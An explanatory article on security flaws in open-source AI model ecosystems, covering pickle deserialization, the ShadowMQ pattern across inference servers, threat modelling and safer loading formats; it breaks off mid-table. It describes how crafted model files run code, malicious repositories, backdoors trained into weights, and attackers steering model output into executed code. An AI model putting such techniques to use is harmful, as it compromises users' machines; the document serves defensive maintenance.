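# Security vulnerabilities in open-source AI models and how maintainers find and fix them

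## What an open-source AI model is made of and who maintains it

An open-source AI model is a trained machine-learning system whose developers publish its files so that anyone can download, run and change it. The main files contain the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training; a large language model has billions of them. Running the model requires a separate program that reads the weights from disk, arranges them into the right structure and passes text or images through. That program is usually open source too, and its developers may have no connection to the people who trained the model. A security flaw can be in the published files, in the software that opens them, or in what the model has learned, and its location largely determines who can fix it.

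Developers share models through model hubs, sites where anyone can publish and download them. The largest is Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of its download history, describes it as the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. In January 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) put the hub's size at around 2.1 million models. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's half-yearly survey (Reynolds, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, 2026), gave a figure of more than 3 million public models on 1 December. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced in September that Nvidia, the chip maker he runs, had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, and promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder.

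### The files in a model repository

Each model on a hub has a model repository, a folder that holds the weights and the other files a program needs to use them. Hugging Face builds its repositories on Git, the version-control system programmers use for source code, as Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues note in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Every change therefore leaves a dated record with its own identifier. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good example because its repository has all the usual parts and the optional one.

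The weights take up nearly all the space, in R1's case hundreds of gigabytes spread over more than a hundred files. DeepSeek published them as safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and the name, shape and number type of each block. Many older repositories use pickle, Python's general storage format, whose files can make the program reading them call functions. Digregorio and colleagues distinguish formats that contain everything needed to rebuild a model from formats that hold only weights or only a configuration. Safetensors is a weights-only format, so R1's weight files don't include instructions for assembling the numbers into a model.

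Those instructions begin in the configuration, a short text file named `config.json`. It lists the architecture's name (the architecture is the design of the network), the number of layers, their width and the vocabulary size. The file contains only data, but it determines which code runs, because the program that reads it uses the architecture's name to choose among the designs it supports. The file can also point to Python code elsewhere in the repository.

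A language model receives text as a sequence of whole numbers. The tokenizer files contain the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into pieces and numbering them, along with reserved tokens, such as one that marks the end of a message. Anyone who edits these files changes the model's input without changing its weights.

A chat model is also trained on conversations in one particular layout. The chat template, a small text program shipped with the model, arranges the messages into that layout before the tokenizer processes them. Most templates use Jinja, a web development language with loops and conditions, so a template can treat one message differently from another. The template runs on every request, but it is easy to miss because in many repositories the whole program is on one long line in the tokenizer's configuration file.

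The optional part is Python code. Model authors ship it, Siddiq and colleagues explain, because a new attention mechanism or a new way of encoding word positions may have no equivalent among the standard components that a configuration file can describe. Without the code, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. R1's repository includes `configuration_deepseek.py`, which defines DeepSeek's own configuration class. Such code runs during loading only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Custom code is common enough that Siddiq and colleagues could analyse around 45,000 repositories containing it, from five hubs. If a library later adds built-in support for the architecture, its users can load the model with the setting off.

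A model usually also comes with a README and a licence. Neither file runs as code, but users copy commands from READMEs, including ones that turn on `trust_remote_code`.

Some models come as a single file in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp (a program for running models on ordinary computers). The file contains the same weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template, but a reviewer needs a tool to see where each one begins and ends.

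### From the hub to a running model

The loader is the library code that reads a model repository and rebuilds the model in memory. For language models it is often Transformers, a library that Hugging Face maintains. The user calls `from_pretrained` with the repository's name. The loader fetches the configuration, looks up the architecture and creates the matching structure. If the configuration points to Python files and the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`, the loader imports those files at this stage. It then copies the weights into place. A separate call sets up the tokenizer and its chat template.

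The import deserves a maintainer's attention because, according to Siddiq and colleagues, the imported files run with the same privileges as any other local Python process. In practice, they can access the user's documents, saved passwords and network connection. The loader also caches the files it downloads. If an attacker has tampered with the cached copy, later loads can run the attacker's code even when the hub repository is clean and the machine is offline.

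To offer the model to other people, an operator adds an inference server, which is software that runs a loaded model and answers requests over a network. vLLM is a widely used example. For each request, the server applies the chat template, turns the result into tokens, runs the model repeatedly to produce new tokens, and converts those back into text. The server loads model files when it starts and accepts requests from strangers while it runs, so its maintainers have to plan for hostile input in both the files and the requests.

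### Who can change what

A maintainer is a person with authority to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. No single maintainer has that authority over every project involved in getting a model from the hub to the server.

| Layer | Who decides on changes | How outsiders' work gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository | The model's authors, through the account that owns it | Pull requests on the hub |
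| Loader and inference server | The maintainers of each library | Pull requests; code copied from other projects; other libraries it depends on |
| Hub | The company or group that runs the site | Uploads from any account holder |
| Derived model | Whoever made it | Weights and files taken from the original |

A pull request is a proposed change that a maintainer can read, discuss and then merge or refuse. Software projects have used them for years, and Hugging Face also provides them for model repositories. Copied code gets less attention. A programmer who adds a new architecture to a library often starts by copying the file for a similar one, including any mistakes in it.

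Hugging Face doesn't require approval for uploads. Siddiq and colleagues report that it gains thousands of models a day, and they consider manual review impractical at that rate. Instead, Hugging Face automatically scans for malware, suspicious contents in pickle files and passwords published by accident, according to Digregorio and colleagues. PyTorch Hub doesn't store models. It fetches them from their authors' repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing source code, while the PyTorch team keeps an official list that authors join by pull request. Digregorio and colleagues judge that most frameworks and hubs only partially address the risks of loading models, often by shifting responsibility to the user.

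The uploader may be an AI agent rather than a person. 凤凰网科技 reports that in September 2026, roughly one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face came from client software that identified itself as an AI agent.

The chain is longest for derived models, which people make from other models by fine-tuning (further training on new examples), merging, or converting them to another format or precision. Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derived models in Hugging Face's summer count, as quoted by Constellation Research, and more than 170,000 by the end of November. Outsiders make most of them. In the summer count, the third-largest source of derived models was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune builds. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a secondhand summary that warrants some caution, counts 28,531 GGUF conversions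 of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54.

If those figures are about right, a person who runs Qwen from a GGUF file is probably using a file that Alibaba did not produce. If Alibaba corrects a mistake in a chat template in its own repository, the conversions keep the old template until their makers rebuild them, and some of those makers will have lost interest long ago. Popular repositories are not necessarily maintained either. According to the same summary, 13 of the hub's 25 most downloaded repositories date from 2022.

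### Vulnerabilities, malicious files and learned flaws

People use "vulnerable model" for problems that have little in common. The most useful way to tell them apart is by who could fix them.

Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, can save an entire model as one archive built around a text description of its layers. One type of layer can contain arbitrary Python code, so Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, that is meant to block unsafe code in those layers. Digregorio and colleagues reviewed the loading code by hand and found vulnerabilities, which are unintended weaknesses in code. These let a crafted model file run an attacker's code on someone else's machine despite safe mode, which is known as remote code execution. Only the Keras maintainers can fix these flaws for everyone, by correcting the library and releasing a new version, which each user then has to install.

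A malicious file is one that somebody planted on purpose. Siddiq and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker downloads a harmless model, adds a payload to its Python code and uploads the result under another account as an improved version. Users turn on `trust_remote_code` because the model will not load otherwise, and the payload runs. The loader has worked as documented, so its maintainers have no bug to fix. The hub operator can take the repository down. If the attacker hijacked a respected account, its owner has to recover it and restore an earlier version of the files. Users who have already loaded the model still have to clean up their compromised machines.

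A flaw in a model's learned behaviour is in its weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to write software, and many of the training examples build database queries by pasting a visitor's input straight into the command. The model learns to do the same and generates code that an attacker can exploit. The files in the repository are all in order, and upgrading the loader doesn't fix the problem. Someone has to train the model further on better examples and release new weights. The company can do this, and so can anyone else with the data and hardware, as long as users are willing to switch to a derived model.

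These categories overlap a little. If an attacker uploads a file crafted to defeat Keras's safe mode, the file is malicious and also exploits a vulnerability in Keras. The hub can delete it, but similar files will keep working until Keras's maintainers fix the flaw. Python code in a model repository may be dangerous only because someone was careless. Siddiq and colleagues mention unsafe start-up code and passwords written into the source, which are ordinary defects for the model's developers to correct. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, is deliberate, but if it has been trained into the weights, developers repair it the same way they would repair bad behaviour the model learned by accident.

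### Open weights and fully open models

How much outsiders can check also depends on how much the developer has published. The developer of an open-weights model releases the weights and the files needed to run them, but withholds the training data and usually the training code. A fully open model includes both. People often call both kinds of model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the code for preparing data, training and running the model, but accepts a detailed description of the data in place of the data itself, so a model can meet the definition without being fully open.

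Few prominent models go even that far. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition asks for. Some models are fully open, however. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, also publishes training data with its Olmo models, along with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training).

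With open weights, an outsider can read the configuration, the chat template and any Python code, test the model on any input, observe its internal values as it runs, and retrain it. But they cannot look up where a behaviour came from. In the database example, someone with only the weights could show that the model recommends unsafe queries. If they also had the training data, they could search for the examples it learned this from, and with checkpoints they could find roughly when the behaviour first appeared.

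Training sets for large models run to trillions of tokens, so people search them rather than read them. Publishing a dataset also doesn't prove that the published weights were trained on it. Repeating the training would test this directly, but almost no outsiders can afford to do so.

### The vocabulary of vulnerability reports

A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. It consists of a year and a serial number, and it gives maintainers, users and scanning tools a common way to refer to the same flaw. A short list of CVEs is weak evidence of safety. Digregorio and colleagues found few CVEs for the protective settings they studied, then uncovered six new flaws, each of which let an attacker run code.

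A CVSS score rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether the victim has to do anything first. The base score doesn't depend on how many people run the affected software.

A security advisory is a project's public notice of a flaw, the versions it affects and the version that fixes it. Advisories were developed for code with numbered releases, so they work well for a loader or an inference server. They are much less useful for a flaw that a model learned in training, because thousands of derived models may have the same flaw but different names and no shared version numbers.

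Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, then publishes it once a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. Projects usually state in a security policy where to send these reports.

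## Finding where flaws enter a shared project

Before maintainers can defend a project, they need a threat model, which is a written statement of what the project protects, whom it protects against, and what it leaves to the user. Most of the work is listing every input that an outsider controls, who checks it, and what it can reach if the check fails.

### Drawing up a threat model

Suppose three volunteers maintain a small library that downloads language models from a hub, loads them and serves them over a network, and can split a large model across two machines. They trace the model from download to finished answer and note every place where data comes in from outside the project. A checklist of parts is useful because people tend to remember the address where requests arrive and forget the other entry points. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues,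 2025) describes the usual parts, which include a model loader, a request parser, input and output processors, and a communicator that passes messages between servers.

The maintainers then read the code forward from each input until they reach a sink, which is an operation that does harm if it receives the wrong value, such as running code, opening a file or querying a database. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) classifies known vulnerabilities in the same way, by identifying what the attacker controlled and reconstructing the steps from there to the vulnerable operation. The method works equally well on code that nobody has attacked yet. There should be a check between the input and the sink, and somebody should be responsible for it. If the maintainers can't name either, they have probably found a flaw.

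For the imaginary library, the result might look like this:

| Input | Who controls it | Who checks it now | What it can reach | What the maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Any account holder on the hub | The loader, which accepts both safetensors and pickle | With pickle, everything the user's account can reach | Refuse pickle by default |
| Configuration | Same | Nobody | The choice of code to run, memory, file paths | Limit sizes; keep paths inside the model's folder |
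| Chat template | Same | Nobody | The template engine, on every request | Run templates in a restricted engine |
| Python code in the model repository | Same | The user, through `trust_remote_code` | Everything the user's account can reach | Keep the setting off by default; leave the choice to the user and document it |
| Prompts and image links in requests | Anyone who can reach the server | The request parser, for length only | Memory and GPU time; through links, local files and the internal network | Limit resources; restrict which links the server follows |
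| Model output | Partly whoever wrote the prompt | Nobody | The code that reads tool calls; other people's web pages and databases | Treat output as untrusted text; warn application developers |
| Messages between the two machines | Anyone who can reach the port | Nobody | With pickle, everything the server can reach | Replace pickle; require a key |
| Pull requests and copied code | Any contributor | One volunteer | Every user's machine, after the next release | Add a second reviewer; record where copied code came from |

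Real vulnerabilities exist for most of these rows. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 CVEs for unsafe deserialization of model files and seven for templates. One of the template flaws was in LiteLLM, a program that gives applications a single interface to many models. LiteLLM passed a chat template to the Jinja engine without adequate checks, so a hostile configuration file could run code on the server. Formats that hold no code also need checks. A library underlying llama.cpp could crash on a corrupted GGUF file because it used a name field without checking that the field had been read.

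Whoever writes the prompt can steer the model's output, but the model output row is easy to leave out because the output seems to come from the project's own software. Ma and colleagues give the example of a document-chat agent in Langroid, a library for building applications on language models. An attacker could induce the model to write a malicious expression, which the program then evaluated as code.

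Maintainers can legitimately leave a risk to the user if they write that decision down and their documentation is consistent with it. SGLang, a popular inference server, has a component that by default accepts connections only from the same machine. According to Antiproof, a group that published three SGLang flaws, every serving example in the official installation guide overrides that default to accept connections from any network. Maintainers should therefore check the threat model against both the code's defaults and the commands people copy.

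Of the entry points in the table, maintainers are most likely to miss messages between machines, because this traffic seems internal to the project. Corgea, a security company, argues that these internal channels need the same review as the code that handles web requests. The channels did not get that review in several of the best-known inference servers.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security examined Llama Stack, Meta's framework for its Llama models. It used ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. The Python version of ZeroMQ has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and passes it straight to pickle. Meta's code called this function on a network port that required no authentication, so anyone who could reach the port could send a message that made the server run code of their choice.

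Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data. The Hacker News (2025) lists two CVSS scores for the flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. Oligo then searched other inference servers for the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle, found it in five more, and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | CVE | Repair | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle, October 2024 | Repaired |
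| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Moved users to a new engine; disclosed the flaw in May 2025 | Maintainers declined to repair the old engine |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Authenticated messages, version 0.18.2, April 2025 | Repaired; related flaws patched in May 2026 |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack instead of pickle, June 2025 | Repaired from version 25.6 |
| SGLang | None for Oligo's finding; several for later ones | Partial fixes; version 0.5.10 closed three further flaws by April 2026 | Pickle still the default in July 2026, with one flaw unpatched |
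| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | None known | Vulnerable in Oligo's report; no repair confirmed |

These repairs don't protect equally well. JSON and msgpack (a compact binary data format) prevent messages from running code. NVIDIA instead added an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, so that the receiver can reject messages from anyone without the key. But an attacker who obtains the key can still send a harmful pickle. The official record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), describes an attacker with local access to the server, a narrower threat than the remote attack Oligo described. A year after NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025), dated 29 April, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorRT-LLM* (2026) listed four more flaws with patches, including another case of unsafe deserialization that only a privileged local user could exploit.

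NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the old V0 engine because the change would be invasive and the engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised users to keep such deployments on a secure network. Oligo is therefore too generous in counting vLLM as fixed. The attack is harder than the one on Meta because an attacker must first compromise the cluster's primary machine or redirect the traffic. The secondary machines connect to the primary one and unpickle what it sends. A mirrored copy of the advisory from vLLM (2025) lists 0.10.0 as the patched version, but its text still contains the refusal to fix. An operator who runs V0 across several machines on a version before 0.10.0 should assume it is exposed.

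Modular's repair was the cleanest. Three commits removed pickle from the affected components, according to SentinelOne, another security vendor. The flaw affected only people who had turned on an experimental feature, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025). But MITRE published that record on 18 November, five months after Oligo's date for the patch, so until then anyone tracking vulnerabilities by CVE had no record to look up.

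SGLang has the longest history of this problem. Oligo reported that its maintainers acknowledged the flaw and then fixed it incompletely. On 5 November 2025, the month Oligo's findings reached the press, SGLang's developers added a new message broker for generating images and other media. The broker again passed network messages to pickle without authentication, and a threat model written in October would not have covered it.

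Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the new broker three months later, along with a similar flaw in a component that a different team maintained. He counted more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads()` in the codebase. Orca scored both flaws 9.8, though each needs an optional feature that ordinary text-only deployments leave off. Stepansky reported them on 4 February 2026. The maintainers didn't answer him or CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures, which contacted them directly on 17 February. The details became public on 12 March, when there was still no official patch. By 7 April, CERT/CC had updated its note to say that version 0.5.10 fixed the problems.

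While waiting, a CERT/CC researcher wrote a patch himself. It made the broker listen only on the local machine by default and read messages as msgpack, falling back to pickle if that failed. As Orca points out, the fallback leaves the original hole in place, because an attacker can send something that isn't valid msgpack. Only the new default of listening locally stops the remote attack, so a reviewer who saw just the msgpack code might wrongly conclude that the flaw was gone.

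In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another flaw of the same kind, with no patch and again no reply. The maintainers had begun moving to msgpack, but the setting that selects pickle was still on by default, and CERT/CC advised operators to turn it off. Action1's *CVE-2026-15969*, a notice from a patch-management software vendor, describes payloads that get past SafeUnpickler, SGLang's filter on what a pickle may call, which suggests that filtering pickle safely is harder than doing without it.

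Sarathi-Serve may never be fixed. It is a research prototype, and Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects, dates the project's last change to 8 January 2026. It is unconfirmed whether that change affected the flaw. The pattern also seems to extend beyond the projects Oligo named. CraftedSignal's *Critical Unauthenticated RCE in ktransformers (CVE-2026-63767)* (2026), an aggregator's brief, reports an unauthenticated pickle flaw in ktransformers, another AI project.

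### How good is the evidence of copying?

Oligo says developers copied the flaw from one project to the next. The evidence for this is strong for part of the chain. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Sarathi-Serve began as a fork (a complete copy) of vLLM, according to the README reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Oligo also says Modular borrowed logic from vLLM and SGLang, but it doesn't quote the code.

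The first link is much weaker because Oligo presents no file that was copied from Meta to vLLM or TensorRT-LLM. Developers of those projects may have chosen the same convenient function independently. The documentation of PyZMQ, the Python library for ZeroMQ, now warns that receiving an object this way can run arbitrary code, but Oligo complains that such warnings are rare. Liu and colleagues classified 929 bugs from five inference engines, including vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, and found that symptoms and causes correlated across engines, with coefficients above 0.5, despite different implementations. Those were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, but the correlations suggest that teams working on the same problem make similar mistakes without copying from each other.

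In either case, when a similar project publishes an advisory, a maintainer should search their own code for the same pattern, including parts they didn't copy. If the code was copied, a comment giving the original project, file and commit makes the comparison much quicker. SGLang's comment helped Oligo's researchers for this reason, and it could have helped SGLang's own maintainers too.

### Which kinds of flaw dominate

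ShadowMQ is severe but not typical. Wang and colleagues collected 529 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects, ranging from training frameworks to chat interfaces. They classified 81.5% as traditional flaws, the kind that occur in any software. The largest group, with 121 cases, was path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads the program outside the folder it should stay in. Injection accounted for 91 cases and faulty access control for 76. Insecure communication in distributed training, the category closest to ShadowMQ, accounted for four.

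Half of the vulnerabilities were in the application layer, which users interact with directly, and another 42.7% were in the software for training, running and monitoring models. These proportions are a better guide to which flaws people find than to which flaws exist, because 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities came from huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software. Bounty hunters look where rewards are available and where they know what to look for, and path traversal is comparatively easy to recognise.

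Wang and colleagues classify the remaining 18.5% as specific to language models, but their definition is broad and includes harmful model files that exploit unsafe deserialization. Ma and colleagues treat the same flaws as conventional because the attack succeeds while the program is loading the file, before the model produces any output. They reserve a separate category for vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only if the model itself does something, such as generating code or choosing a tool.

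Very few vulnerabilities meet the stricter definition. Ma and colleagues searched three public databases for known vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on huntr and found 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five researchers reviewed them by hand and judged 116 to be related to language models. Only 41 of those, or 1.4% of the 2,888, required the model to act. This differs from Wang and colleagues' figure partly because huntr covers machine-learning software in general, while Wang and colleagues selected projects that support language models.

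Those 41 flaws are unusually dangerous, however. Just over half are rated critical, a much higher share than among the conventional flaws, though the exact share means little with so few cases. They are severe because the model's text goes directly to something that executes it. In 20 of them the program executed code or expressions that the model had written, and in seven it ran a database query from the model.

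This suggests that the volunteers with the small library should first check file paths, access control and deserialization, where long-established methods apply. Checking model output becomes urgent if the library ever passes it to something that can execute it. If the library only returns text to the caller, a clear warning to application developers may be enough.

### What developers discuss in public

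Vulnerability databases contain only the flaws that people report. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE, instead examines what developers write to one another. The researchers collected about 206,000 discussions from Hugging Face and two million issues and discussions from linked GitHub projects. A search for words such as "vulnerability", "security" and "CVE" matched about 1% of the posts. They then trained a small language model to recognise security problems that the writer hadn't labelled as such, and the share rose to 14%. Together with posts they had confirmed by hand, this gave them 312,868 security-related posts.

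The researchers manually checked a sample of the posts the classifier had flagged and found that 13.3% were false positives. Still, the classifier doesn't seem to inflate the total by much. When the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen posts without security keywords, they marked 18 as security-related. The sample is small, but it suggests a share at least as high as the classifier's.

The definition makes a bigger difference. Nguyen and colleagues count any condition, accidental or hostile, that undermines the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, so even a crash counts. From 753 posts, they built a taxonomy of 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. Incompatibility between files, frameworks and other software was the most frequent group of issues, appearing in about a third of those posts. Most maintainers would call these compatibility bugs. The 312,868 posts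 do not represent that many vulnerabilities, and only 320 of them were linked to a CVE.

Maintainers can still use the finding. Someone who reports that a model file crashes the loader probably won't use the word "security". The GGUF crash mentioned earlier would look like this kind of report in an issue tracker, yet it received a CVE. Searching old issues for "CVE" will miss most of these reports. Maintainers can instead check each crash report against the threat model and look more closely if the data that caused the crash came from an outsider.

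The same posts also show users undoing a project's protections. According to one discussion about ComfyUI, an image-generation program, people who copied an option without understanding it had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the public internet.

Developers often had solutions for problems in software. The researchers recorded 201 mentions of insecure dependencies and 192 of solutions involving dependencies and the supply chain. For models, they recorded 164 mentions of issues and 33 of the main solutions, which were careful prompting and content filters. For data, the figures were 77 and 6. The categories don't match one to one, so these aren't success rates, but the difference is large. The solutions for models were also indirect. A content filter, for example, can block a harmful answer without changing the model's weights.

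### Do many eyes make bugs shallow?

In the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond summed up a common argument for open source: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The idea is that if anyone can read the code, someone will notice a mistake and someone will know how to fix it.

ShadowMQ supports part of this. Because the source code was public, Oligo could search several companies' servers for one pattern and trace where it had come from. An outsider at CERT/CC wrote a patch for SGLang without waiting for its maintainers, and operators could apply similar changes themselves. Ordinary users also notice problems. Nguyen and colleagues recount how attackers published releases of the image-recognition library Ultralytics with a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Developers reported on GitHub that the published package didn't match the source code, and other projects traced mining on their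 users' machines to the compromised releases.

However, base models get more attention than the models derived from them. Nguyen and colleagues found an average of 2.55 security reports per base model on Hugging Face and 1.69 per derived model. Google's gemma-2b had 80 discussions of all kinds, while one of its fine-tuned variants had three. More people use the popular models and write in about them, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean a model is less secure. With tens of thousands of conversions and fine-tunes in circulation, many have probably never been read carefully by anyone.

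The case against relying on openness is that public code may go unread. Anyone could see SGLang's comment about vLLM and the call to pickle. According to Oligo, SGLang's GitHub page names xAI, AMD, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among its adopters, but this wide use doesn't appear to have led anyone to a complete fix. Popularity may even make review worse, because a developer who copies a file from a respected project can assume that others have already examined it, and a reviewer may assume the same about the copy.

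A fix also needs someone with the authority to merge it. The SGLang reports went unanswered while a finished patch was available, and two teams owned the affected components. Services can remain vulnerable even after a fix is published. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 language-model services on the public internet and found that 45.6% were affected by at least one known, remotely exploitable vulnerability.

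These studies don't show that closed software is safer, because they don't include comparable closed inference servers, whose flaws outsiders would have more trouble finding and counting. They also don't measure how many people reviewed each piece of code, which a direct test of Raymond's claim would require. They do support the narrower claim that public code makes a flaw much easier to find for someone who knows the pattern and has a reason to search. In the ShadowMQ case, those who found the flaws were mostly security companies with products to sell, not the thousands of developers who used the software.

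The argument that more readers will find more flaws is weakest for model weights. A reader can spot `pickle.loads()` in a source file, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading through several billion numbers. Outsiders can still test published weights, but few of them have the hardware to retrain a model if they find a problem.

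## Writing code that loads models safely

The files in a model repository can usually affect more of a system than any other input in a threat model, because the loader has to turn them into objects in memory. Some formats let the file's author control how those objects are built. A loader's maintainers therefore decide which formats to accept and how much an untrusted file can influence the code that runs. The second decision matters even for formats that store only data.

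### How reading a pickle file runs code

Pickle can store almost any Python object, including a complete neural network, because a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object. Python's unpickler carries out the instructions in order. It keeps its working values on a stack, and each instruction either adds a value at the top or uses the values already there. For a file from PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, that holds the weights of one layer, the steps are roughly these:

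1. The unpickler reads an import instruction with the names of a module and of something inside it, in this case Python's ordered dictionary class. It imports the module and puts the class on the stack.
2. It adds an empty group of arguments. A call instruction then takes the class and the arguments off the stack, calls the class, and puts the result, an empty dictionary, in their place.
3. It adds the layer's name as text.
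4. It imports a PyTorch function that rebuilds a tensor (a block of numbers with a shape), adds the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers, and calls the function.
5. It stores the tensor in the dictionary under the layer's name.
6. At the stop instruction, it returns the value on top of the stack.

Another instruction changes an existing object, either by setting its attributes or by calling a method its class provides for restoring state.

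The ordinary unpickler accepts any name that Python can import. It treats a function that starts another program the same way as one that rebuilds a tensor, so an attacker only has to write a file that names the former and supplies its arguments. Siddiq and colleagues note that attackers use `__reduce__`, a method that lets a class specify which function pickle should call when it rebuilds an object. This method is an official Python feature.

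A pickle file can run code while it is being read, so checking the result afterwards is too late. A loader that unpickles a file and then verifies that it received a dictionary of tensors has already run any code the file's author included. The file can still produce a working model, in which case the user sees nothing unusual.

To find pickle, reviewers can search the code for the calls that read it, such as `pickle.load`, `joblib.load`, `torch.load`, and `numpy.load` with `allow_pickle` turned on. This is more reliable than checking file extensions, because PyTorch's own format wraps pickle data in a container and scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning, often saves it as `.joblib`, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Old calls can remain in less-used parts of well-known libraries. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face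 Diffusers CogView4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (December 2025) described unsafe deserialization in the checkpoint-parsing code of Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models.

### Restricted loaders

One remedy keeps the pickle format but limits what the instructions can import. When the `weights_only` setting of PyTorch's `torch.load` is on, PyTorch uses its own unpickler. According to Digregorio and colleagues, this unpickler rebuilds only tensors and simple values, such as numbers and text, and blocks new imports during loading.

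For years programmers had to turn the setting on themselves. PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, turned it on by default. This protected much code that nobody had revised, but broke programs that loaded complete model objects. Their maintainers could add the missing classes to the permitted list or, at much greater risk, turn the setting off. Unit 42's account suggests that a list of permitted functions still applies when full pickle loading is on, but Digregorio and colleagues found that PyTorch enforces no restrictions in that mode, and maintainers should assume they are right.

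The restricted loader was itself vulnerable in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, where a crafted file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. PyTorch's maintainers disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, in April 2025, almost three months after they released version 2.6, which contained the fix. A project that loads PyTorch files should both set `weights_only=True` explicitly and require version 2.6 or later, since neither step is enough alone.

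The setting also limits what a file can contain. The weights arrive without the code that defines the architecture, so the user has to get that code separately. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the user then has to trust another file instead. The setting improves security if the architecture code comes from a library the user already has, but it helps little if the code comes from the same stranger as the weights.

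PickleBall, a research tool from 2025, tries to let model files load more than tensors while still restricting what they can use. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which functions and classes a legitimate model from that library would need, and builds a library-specific list of permissions for the loader to enforce. In the researchers' tests, it stopped every malicious file but also rejected 51 of 252 benign models. A company that loads a few known model types and can correct the lists by hand could tolerate that. In a general-purpose loader, users whose harmless models were rejected would probably look for a way to turn the protection off.

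### Formats without instructions

Other formats, such as safetensors, have no instructions for importing code or calling functions. A safetensors file begins with an eight-byte number giving the length of a JSON header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end position. The header may also include a small dictionary of text notes. The rest of the file contains the tensors' values. The loader still has to check that the positions lie inside the file and agree with the shapes. Outside auditors reviewed the safetensors library in 2023.

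A GGUF file starts with a short header, followed by named settings that cover the architecture, the tokenizer and usually the chat template, then a description of each tensor, and finally the tensor values. A program such as llama.cpp already contains the code for each architecture it supports, and the file can only select one of them. The program still has to treat every length and count in the file as untrusted, especially since llama.cpp is written in C and C++, where a wrong length can make a program read or write outside its own memory.

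| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | Imports outside a short list | Restores weights only; depends on a correct restricted unpickler |
| PickleBall | Imports that the model's library would not need | Rejected about a fifth of benign models; needs the library's source code |
| safetensors | Any import or call from the weights file | Architecture and settings must come from other files |
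| GGUF | Any import or call while reading weights and settings | Works only for architectures the program supports; parsing errors; the template still runs |
| ONNX | Any operation outside a fixed set | Suits running models better than training them; many scikit-learn models don't convert |

ONNX is a format that describes a model as a graph of standard operations. Digregorio and colleagues report that scikit-learn's documentation calls it the most secure of the library's options.

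Converting an old model to any of these formats requires opening the pickle file at least once. Maintainers should do the conversion with a restricted loader, or on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, and publish only the converted file.

### Data that chooses code

A loader that reads a class name from a JSON file, imports the class, and calls it with arguments from the same file recreates pickle's import and call instructions, even though JSON itself can't run code. Digregorio and colleagues found versions of this mistake in two libraries that advertised safer loading.

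Keras's safe mode blocks arbitrary Python code in Lambda layers. The other library is Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for storing scikit-learn models. It saves a model as a JSON description and, before loading it, lists any types that aren't trusted by default for the user to approve. The researchers found three flaws in each library.

| Library | CVE | What the loader got wrong | Fix |
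|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | Accepted ordinary functions from any module as layers | Version 3.9 limits imports to trusted modules |
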